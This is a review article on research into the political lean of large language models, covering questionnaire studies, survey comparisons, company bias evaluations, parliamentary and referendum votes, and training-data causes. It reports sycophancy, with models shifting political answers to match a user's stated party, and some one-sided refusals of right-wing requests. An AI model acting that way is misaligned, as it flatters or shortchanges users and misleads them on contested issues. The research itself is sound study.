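# Political bias in large language models: direction, evidence and causes

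## What political questionnaires find, and what they measure

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and since early 2023 researchers have repeatedly reported that the assistants' answers to political questions fall left of centre. Political lean here means a consistent tendency, intended or not, to favour one side of political disputes.

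Companies build an assistant in several steps, and a political lean could enter at any of them. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a document but often fails to answer a question. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, people wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts by quality, and OpenAI trained a reward model on those rankings to score further attempts.

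Calling the lean a bias requires saying what it departs from, which could be public opinion, the midpoint between the parties, or the evidence. These reference points can differ. If two thirds of voters back one party's position, an assistant that mirrors the public will not be at the midpoint. If the parties disagree about a fact, an assistant that follows the evidence may side entirely with one of them. Questionnaires add a fourth reference point, the zero on their own scale, which the test's designers choose.

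### The founding studies

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, tested ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022. They first used two voting advice applications, which are public questionnaires that match a person's policy answers to those of parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements and the Dutch StemWijzer has 30. On the German test, ChatGPT had to reply agree, disagree or neutral. Its answers were a 72.4% match with the Greens, 55.3% with the Conservatives and 38.2% with the party labelled Nationalists in the paper. On the Dutch test, its closest match was also the green party, GroenLinks, at 47%. In the 2021 national elections, the German Greens won only 14.8% of the vote and GroenLinks 5.2%.

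The third instrument was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that later studies used more than any other. Respondents rate 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", on a four-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree, with no neutral option. The test then places them on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. ChatGPT's answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant.

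The paper's count of 630 statements includes repeats; only 130 are distinct. The repeats help show how stable the results are. The Greens always came first or tied for first when the researchers reversed the order of the German statements, negated them, translated them or made them more formal. The size of the match was less stable, falling from 72.4% to 65.8% when the researchers simply repeated the same prompts in the same order.

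The paper's finding that ChatGPT was 13.7 points more favourable to the Socialists than German voters were deserves less weight than its other figures. The authors divided each party's match score by the sum of all six scores and treated the result as a vote share. This formula flattens the differences between parties, giving the Nationalists, the worst match, about 11% and the Greens only about 20%. Any small party of the left will therefore look heavily over-supported.

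Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used the Compass's 62 items but not its scoring. They had the model answer each item with no role assigned, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. They did this 100 times, shuffling the items each round, and averaged the answers to each item. Across the 62 averages, the default answers, given with no role, correlated at 0.96 with the Democrat answers and at −0.12 with the Republican ones. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The default answers were close to opposite only to those the model gave as a "radical" Republican (−0.86). They also correlated strongly with the answers it gave as a supporter of Lula in Brazil (0.97) and of Labour in Britain (0.98). As a check, the model also answered 62 politically neutral questions, and there both the Democrat and Republican answers agreed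 closely with the default.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to +10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, and they leaned the same way on most of the other tests. However, the Nolan Test placed most of the same models near the centre, a disparity that Rozado did not explain but said needed investigating. Five base models also scored near the centre, but their answers were often incoherent, and random answers also produce scores near the centre.

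The pattern has held in larger samples. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three questionnaires and found nearly all of them left-libertarian on the Compass, with none in either right-hand quadrant. The Compass's social axis had almost no correlation with another test's scale for state authority (0.05), but correlated fairly strongly with that test's scale for cultural progressivism (−0.64). "Libertarian" in these results therefore mostly means culturally progressive, and is a poor guide to a model's answers on the power of the state.

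### Comparing models with real respondents

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with those of people who had answered the same questions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, draws on the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a nationally representative US survey that records how Democrats, Republicans and other groups answered each question.

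The comparison needs a distance between two sets of answers, and it should respect the order of the options: "strongly agree" is further from "disagree" than from "agree". The Wasserstein distance does this. Take an invented item with four ordered options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Running totals after options 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70, 90, 100 |
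| Democrats | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50, 80, 95 |
| Republicans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10, 30, 60 |

The model's running totals differ from the Democrats' by 20, 10 and 5 percentage points, which sum to 0.35. The largest possible sum is 3, reached when everyone on one side picks the first option and everyone on the other picks the last. Dividing 0.35 by 3 gives a distance of about 0.12. The differences from the Republicans are 60, 60 and 40 points, which sum to 1.60 and give a distance of about 0.53. A model that always picked option 1 would be 0.25 from the Democrats and 0.67 from the Republicans. It would still be closer to the Democrats, but further from both groups than the first model is, because neither group is unanimous.

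Santurkar and colleagues used this measure and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal Americans than to those of the American public as a whole. Researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, extended the comparison to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which takes its questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey.

*Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to 16 questions on political economy with those of European Social Survey respondents. ChatGPT also placed itself on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. Its answers resembled those of respondents who were further left than it had placed itself, especially on the environment, civil rights and inequality. A model's description of its own politics therefore seems to be a poor guide to its answers.

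### Forced answers and shifting wording

The Motoki paper drew wide press coverage and a sharp rebuttal. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported putting the same 62 items to ChatGPT. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered only five directly. GPT-3.5, the version most people used, declined on 33. The Motoki paper had recorded no refusals, which Narayanan and Kapoor attributed to its choice of model and its prompt. It had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not run on, and its prompt required a rigid list giving, for each statement, the model's choice, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's.

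The same post reports a more serious problem with that list, which Colin Fraser found. When he asked for the Republican's answer before the Democrat's, the model's "own" choices agreed with Republicans most of the time. Shuffling the 62 items does not prevent this, because the effect comes from the order of the roles. The 0.96 may therefore reflect the prompt's layout more than a political lean, and it should carry little weight. The results of Hartmann and Rozado do not depend on that figure.

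The team's next paper, *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), changed several of the disputed features. It tested GPT-4 and used real Pew respondents as the partisans for comparison. GPT-4 was asked 200 times to answer as an average American. Its answers followed those of left-wing Americans with a slope of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the actual average American. These results, from 19 questions, are good evidence that GPT-4 gives a skewed picture of the public, but weaker evidence of its own lean, because the prompt told it to leave its own views out.

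They also had GPT-4 write short essays on 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, 20 of each, and used a separate language model to score how similar they were. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including US military supremacy, with two ties. Images leaned further left than the essays. ChatGPT also refused to draw the right-wing view of three themes (racial equality, racial disparities and transgender acceptance) but never refused to draw a left-wing view. Both exercises again compare the model's general output with its own notion of what a left-winger or right-winger would produce.

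In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) challenged the questionnaire method itself. Ten of the 12 earlier Political Compass studies they reviewed used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Of all ten models tested, a version of Mistral gave the most valid answers, but it still gave none for about a quarter of the items. Invalid responses usually included a statement that the model had no opinions, and they often gave arguments for both sides.

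The team then varied the wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to state its opinion, instead of asking how it perceived a proposition, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on economics and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social axis. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass's 2020 map. When GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model wrote opinion pieces instead of choosing set answers, they switched from agreeing to disagreeing on roughly a third of the propositions, and most of the changes on economic items were to the right.

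Yet both models stayed left-libertarian under all ten wordings of the multiple-choice test. Rozado makes much the same point in reply, arguing that results are hardly unstable if they lean the same way across retakes, models and tests, but grants that the complaint about forced choices is stronger. The two sides are mostly arguing about different quantities, the direction of a model's lean and its exact coordinates. Rewording changes the coordinates but not the direction, so a claim that one model sits two points to the left of another needs far more than a single run of each.

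Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, did those runs on eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They sampled 300 configurations of the Compass for each model and condition, varying the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. The larger models still averaged left-libertarian. Changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but each model seemed to have one political position that translation shifted slightly, rather than a separate outlook for each language.

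Their item-level figures also show that the lean is only partial. In the largest Gemma model, about 70% of the answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, where chance would give 50%. The smallest Gemma model scored exactly 50%. Its answers bore no relation to the propositions, but its position near the centre of the map would make it look moderate. A score near zero is also hard to interpret because strong views can cancel out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found strong, opposing positions on different issues behind moderate averages.

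### Who the model takes the asker to be

The standard test prompt doesn't identify the asker. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to what it infers the user believes or wants, was already well documented. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) suspected that it was affecting the political scores, so in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* they varied the asker and kept the questions fixed.

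The study tested six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The first phase repeated the usual exercise with the Compass, 25 items from Pew's Political Typology quiz and 1,540 items from the American Trends Panel. All six models leaned left on all three. By the distance explained above, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of all the panel items, and on 75–82% of the 293 items that divide the parties most.

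The second phase used the 500 most partisan panel items and the other two tests, with one sentence added before each question. One version read, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

| Asker | Share of the 500 items closer to Democrats, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
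| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted the most, falling to 14–15%. On the Compass, all six models except GPT-4o crossed into the right half. When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, each model stayed within five points of its default.

The Republican cue moved the answers about eight times as far as the Democratic one. Part of the difference arises because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the items has little room to move further toward them. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest a further reason, that the default prompt already implies an asker who wants a left-coded answer. To test this, they asked the models which option the asker was hoping to hear on each of the 30 most partisan items. The models named the Democratic option 75% of the time when the asker was unidentified, 87% when the asker was a progressive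 Democrat, and 19% when the asker was a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the unidentified asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, usually citing the multiple-choice format.

This is suggestive, but some of the supplementary results don't fit it well. When the models rated the unidentified asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, close to the midpoint. The answers also barely changed when the asker was described as an ordinary American, a retiree with a postal survey or a student doing civics homework. The largest of these shifts was 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same items. If the default lean were mainly deference to an imagined academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers.

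Another possible explanation for the large swing is that a model treats "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The authors accept that this probably plays some part. They argue that it is not the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). This is weak evidence, because the same correlation would appear if all the models were imitating the same conservative, since those that started further left would have further to move.

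Törnberg and Schimmel still call the default lean real because it appeared in every model on all three instruments, and on a large majority of the politically charged items. Their coding of the Compass also supports this. They count 36 propositions where agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 where it is the left-wing one, so a model inclined to agree with whatever it reads would score right, yet these models scored left. But they reject the inference from that score to a fixed ideology. The same model can answer a Republican who mentions being one quite differently from a Republican who does not, and an audit with one standard prompt records only the answers given to the second.

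### Drift between 2023 and 2026

The direction of the scores is clearer than whether they have changed over these years. A study in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* found that newer versions of ChatGPT had shifted noticeably to the right while remaining left-libertarian. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) found both versions consistently left-libertarian on the Compass. In the April 2026 tests by Törnberg and Schimmel, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5 had almost the same default Compass score, between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 to +2. Comparing scores from different papers can't establish a trend, since changing one verb moved GPT-3.5's score further than most plausible drift would. That would require testing successive versions on the same prompts, in many wordings.

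## Evidence from open-ended answers, real votes and users

Most people who ask an assistant about politics ask an open-ended question and get an answer in the model's own words. Röttger and colleagues had criticised the Political Compass for ignoring this, and in a 2025 study they had models write texts about debated issues. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the texts aligned closely with US Democrats rather than Republicans. Open-ended answers have no built-in score, so someone has to judge whether they lean, and the results depend on who judges and what they look for.

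### Ordinary readers as judges

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed anonymised answers head to head to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and each model's score was the average of its ratings.

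*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Democrats and Republicans rated nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw it in the models of all eight companies rather than seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes a rerun on models released by late summer 2025, in which respondents placed xAI's Grok furthest left. Gemini was the only major model they did not rate as noticeably left-leaning.

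One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", and left out deterrence and the families of victims. Respondents rated this answer as left-leaning. Gemini gave arguments from both sides, and respondents rated its answer as neutral.

The Democrats' ratings are the most telling, because if Republicans were only reacting to facts they disliked, Democrats would have had little reason to call the same answers slanted. The questions were also mostly about values, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, perceived slant depends on the reader as well as the text, and it doesn't measure distance from a fixed standard. Hall concedes that a correct answer can look biased and that a neutral-looking one can be wrong. In February 2024, for example, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or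 Musk's memes had done society more harm, and it said that was up to the individual to decide.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers then used more words such as "complex" and "balance", and respondents found them less slanted and of higher quality. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted highest in quality, above answers that leaned their own way.

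Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked about each side's approval of an answer instead of the answer's slant. An answer can avoid favouring either side and still please nobody, as a refusal does. To define neutrality, they therefore first discard any answer if another one wins more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From the answers that remain, they then choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

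They took 200 prompts on 20 contested issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and had 7,434 Americans rate the answers without knowing which model had written them. Participants first gave their own position on each issue, so the two sides are people who disagree about that issue, whatever their party. Approval runs from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
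|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

GPT-5.4 had the widest gap of the five defaults, at 0.12. An openly liberal answer had a gap of 0.28, so GPT-5.4's default leaned liberal, but less than half as much as open advocacy. The direction also varied by issue, and most of the defaults pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech.

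Grok's gap was near zero largely because its liberal lean on some issues, such as abortion, offset its conservative lean on others, such as deportation. On 19 of the 20 issues, some other answer was better for one side and no worse for the other than Grok's. The two-paragraph answer came closest to the study's definition of neutrality on 60% of issues, and each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 lower than for an answer that took that side. The drop was much larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%, because many participants objected to any presentation of the other side's view.

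### The Washington Post test

Schaul (2026) put the Westwood team's questions to newer models in June 2026 for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* A reporter, rather than surveyed readers, marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The models had to answer in 30 words, fewer than in the original study. The Post also asked each question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers; its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

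GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. It endorsed single-payer health care and abolishing the electoral college. Among the other models in the Post's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini gave both sides in all their other answers.

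Two of these models have a conservative or "anti-woke" reputation. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-only answers. Arya comes from the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises its "conservative principles", but it responded with a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude normally has more room for context. This objection has some merit, since 30 words is barely enough for one argument from each side, so the test partly measures which side a model drops when it must be brief. However, Gemini usually included both sides under the same limit, and GPT-5.5 almost always dropped the right's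 argument. The coding also treats any two-sided answer as balanced, even on questions where few readers would want balance. For example, only Gemini offered an argument for using the US military to conquer territory for its resources.

In another test that spring, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers on elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This result is harder to use as evidence of a lean because the figure combines three kinds of failure and doesn't show the direction of the bias.

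### What the companies count as bias

OpenAI set out its own measure in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the answers on five faults, which OpenAI calls axes:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's phrase in scare quotes.
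- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for one.
- **Political refusals:** declining to engage without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral prompts produced little bias and charged prompts a moderate amount. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

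These scores add up faults in either direction, so they can show that a model has become less opinionated but not which way it leans. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. That figure counts all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean bias in one political response out of ten.

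*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compares how a model responds to requests from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for the Republicans'. A pair counts as even-handed if the model helps with both in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic separately counted how often each model refused and how often it acknowledged opposing views. Among the four models it listed, the rate of acknowledging opposing views ranged from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Opus 4.1.

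The set-up may have given Claude an advantage over GPT-5. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Anthropic says these prompts can appreciably affect the scores, and Claude's included an instruction to be even-handed. Gemini had no system prompt and still scored highest, so the lack of one does not by itself explain GPT-5's lower score.

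The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude was stricter in some of the disputed cases, failing pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was more persuasive. Hall objects to both companies' use of their own models as judges, because models' ratings of slant often differed from Americans' ratings in the Stanford and Dartmouth data. The agreement between Claude and GPT-5 may reflect errors that both models make.

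In later system cards, the reports it issues with its models, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. It also says that Sonnet 5 performed much like earlier models on the company's tests of "bias and integrity".

Grok's apparent bias depends heavily on the measure. Survey respondents in 2025 rated it the most left-leaning major model, yet it scored 96% on Anthropic's paired-prompt test that year. Both results can be right, because a model may argue either side equally well on request and still take the left's position when a user asks what should happen. Paired prompts also reward a model for giving each user the case they want, which OpenAI's escalation axis would penalise. This difference matters because models adjust to the asker's apparent politics, as Törnberg and Schimmel showed.

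### Votes on real proposals

Researchers can also have a model vote on proposals that politicians or citizens have already decided. The results again depend on the comparison group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that models looked fairly moderate compared with US legislators and judges, but that all of them fell on the Democratic side compared with ordinary voters.

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the persuasive preambles and kept the operative clauses. The models could vote for or against, and could also abstain on the Spanish motions. In all three countries, they agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right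 ones. The models were small or old, however. The best known were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and most of the others had seven to nine billion parameters.

The team also used the parties' votes to place the models on maps that political scientists draw from expert ratings of parties. On the Dutch map, the models were centre-left on economics. On culture, where higher scores mean more traditional, they scored around 5 to 6, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. This fits poorly with the questionnaire results, in which models were above all culturally progressive.

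Agreement scores can also mislead because a model that tends to answer "for" will match whichever parties support the most motions, whatever their politics. A second experiment avoids this by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party named as its sponsor, so any difference in support must come from the party's name. Support usually fell when the sponsor was a right-wing party such as the Dutch PVV or Spain's Vox, and GPT-4o mini showed this clearly in all three countries.

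Swiss data point to a different conclusion about newer models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) first compared 66 models' answers to the voting advice questionnaire Smartvote with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models fell left of the parliamentary average and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. The study then gave flagship models the official summaries of 48 national referenda held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no. Gemini refused nearly every time, which left eight models.

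On the referenda, most of the eight models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte or the centre-right FDP. They were 22 percentage points closer to Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats, whereas on Smartvote they had been four points closer to the Social Democrats. All eight moved in the same direction, and a model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted on the referenda.

Part of the change comes from the answer scale. Smartvote has four options and gives partial credit for a close answer, whereas a ballot has two options and gives no partial credit, so Barmettler warns against reading much into the size of each party's drop. The paper argues that the scale cannot explain why a different party ranked first, but concedes that it cannot fully separate the scale's effect from a real change in behaviour.

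Barmettler favors caution as the explanation. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that rejects more proposals once it sees specific bills will agree with those parties less often, even if it has not become more right-wing. Grok's votes fit this explanation well, since it rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, at almost the same rate for progressive and conservative ones.

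The models may have remembered the results of the votes, which is a more serious problem than Barmettler allows. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes, and its training data probably included news of many of them. Barmettler argues that remembered results could not produce the shift between parties, but a model that repeats the results will agree most with whichever party wins most often, which in Switzerland is usually one near the centre. The models did about as well on votes held after their release, which counts against memory as the explanation, although for some models this check covered only eight votes.

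### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters ask a chatbot which party to choose instead of filling in a questionnaire. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Aarhus University tested such advice around Denmark's 2026 election in the research brief *Who would ChatGPT vote for and why should we care?* The models' answers to Danish candidate questionnaires placed them in the centre or left of centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

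The researchers then created fictional voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice, although all three are established right-wing parties.

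The chatbots seem to have steered many right-of-centre voters to the wrong right-of-centre party. This fault differs from a simple lean to the left, because one of the favoured parties is on the right. Such bad advice could affect votes. In a 2012 study that Barmettler cites, 67% of Smartvote's users reported that the tool had influenced their decision.

### Whether slanted chatbots change minds

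Experiments suggest that conversations with a politically biased model can shift people's views, even when the bias doesn't match their party. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT, a version with a liberal bias or a version with a conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its side than those who used the ordinary one. Because the ordinary version was the baseline, the experiment did not measure whether ChatGPT's default lean also shifts views.

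A 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. Trump supporters leaned more towards Joe Biden after debating with a model, and Stray and colleagues cite the study as an example of influence without intent to persuade. A shift in opinion after one conversation may not change how someone votes, and it may fade before an election.

Users' suspicion may also limit the effect. Politicians increasingly portray chatbots as partisan, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that chatbots are less persuasive to people who perceive them as politically biased. This protects users only if they notice the slant. Respondents in the 2025 survey did notice it, but they had been asked to look for it and had another model's answer for comparison.

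## Where the lean comes from: training data, fine-tuning and deliberate steering

Competing companies in several countries have built models that lean the same way, which suggests a shared cause. The companies train their models on similar kinds of text and use similar methods to turn base models into assistants, and either could produce the lean. A few developers have also deliberately tried to change their models' political lean, with uneven results.

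### Pretraining data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers have to study models whose makers publish it. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because their datasets do not overlap. They drew random samples of 200,000 documents from most of the datasets and 500,000 from the largest, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

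| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
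| DPO mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Language models may mislabel slant. When the team tested them on news articles that people had already rated, the models correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so their labels probably understate the imbalance. The team also counted news outlets by their known leaning, without using a language model, and found an imbalance in the same direction in all three pretraining datasets where this count was possible.

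The team then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state and restricting migration. For each issue, they subtracted the number of documents against from the number in favour and divided by the total of the two, so three documents in favour for every one against gives 0.5. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting advice applications, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across many wordings.

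The average correlation between data and model was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already reached 0.91 to 0.92, and its fine-tuned versions reached 0.93 to 0.96. Pythia was the exception, at 0.66, which is not statistically significant because so many of its answers were unusable.

These correlations do not prove that the data caused the stances. Each rests on only eight points, one per issue, and Falcon's 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. More seriously, the pretraining datasets match each other on these issues even more closely than the models match them (0.96 on average), so Falcon's answers would presumably match The Pile, which it never trained on, about as well as they match its own data. Anything that makes both web authors and the people who write fine-tuning examples favour environmental protection would produce the same pattern. Ceron and colleagues call the link "associative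 rather than causal".

Experiments that change the training data and measure the effect on the model provide better evidence. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small, older models on partisan news and Reddit posts. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the Political Compass's social axis. Pretraining text can therefore change a model's politics. But each model was trained on concentrated text from one side, which is very different from a dataset in which one document in twenty is political and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by two to one.

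### Base models before and after fine-tuning

If the lean came from pretraining, base models should already have it. Rozado tested five base models and called the result inconclusive. Their scores were near the centre, which seems to count against a pretraining origin, but 42% of their responses were unusable, compared with 11% for the assistants. When Rozado checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the automatic scoring only 56% of the time.

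Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared base and fine-tuned models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families and also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, each in 30 versions, and mostly let the models answer in their own words. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. They then subtracted the left-wing figure from the right-wing figure and halved the result, giving a score from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). For example, a model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left-wing figure of 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its right-wing figure is −0.2 and its score is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores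 zero, so a general tendency to agree is not counted as a political lean.

In all three families, the base models scored around zero and the fine-tuned models scored further left. However, the base models' scores were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. One version of Llama 2 looked moderately left-wing when asked to "give your opinion" and strongly right-wing when asked to "please respond".

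This seems to conflict with the finding by Ceron and colleagues that most base models already share their data's stances. Noise can explain much of the difference. A base model that prefers the left-wing option 70% of the time when it answers coherently, but answers six questions in ten at random, will pick the left-wing option 58% of the time overall. That is hard to tell from chance on a 62-item quiz. A correlation depends on the pattern of stances across issues, not their size, so a faint lean can still correlate at 0.9 with the data's stances.

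*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a later study by the same author, points the same way. It used three methods that suit base models better than a quiz. Rozado compared the models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had another model label the slant of their policy recommendations, and scored how positively they wrote about politicians on each side. Base models leaned mildly left on all three and looked centrist only on the questionnaires. Assistants leaned further left than base models throughout. Most likely, pretraining leaves a weak lean and fine-tuning makes it stronger, or at least easier to see. Rozado allows that fine-tuning could be politically neutral and only make the model coherent enough to express what it had already learned.

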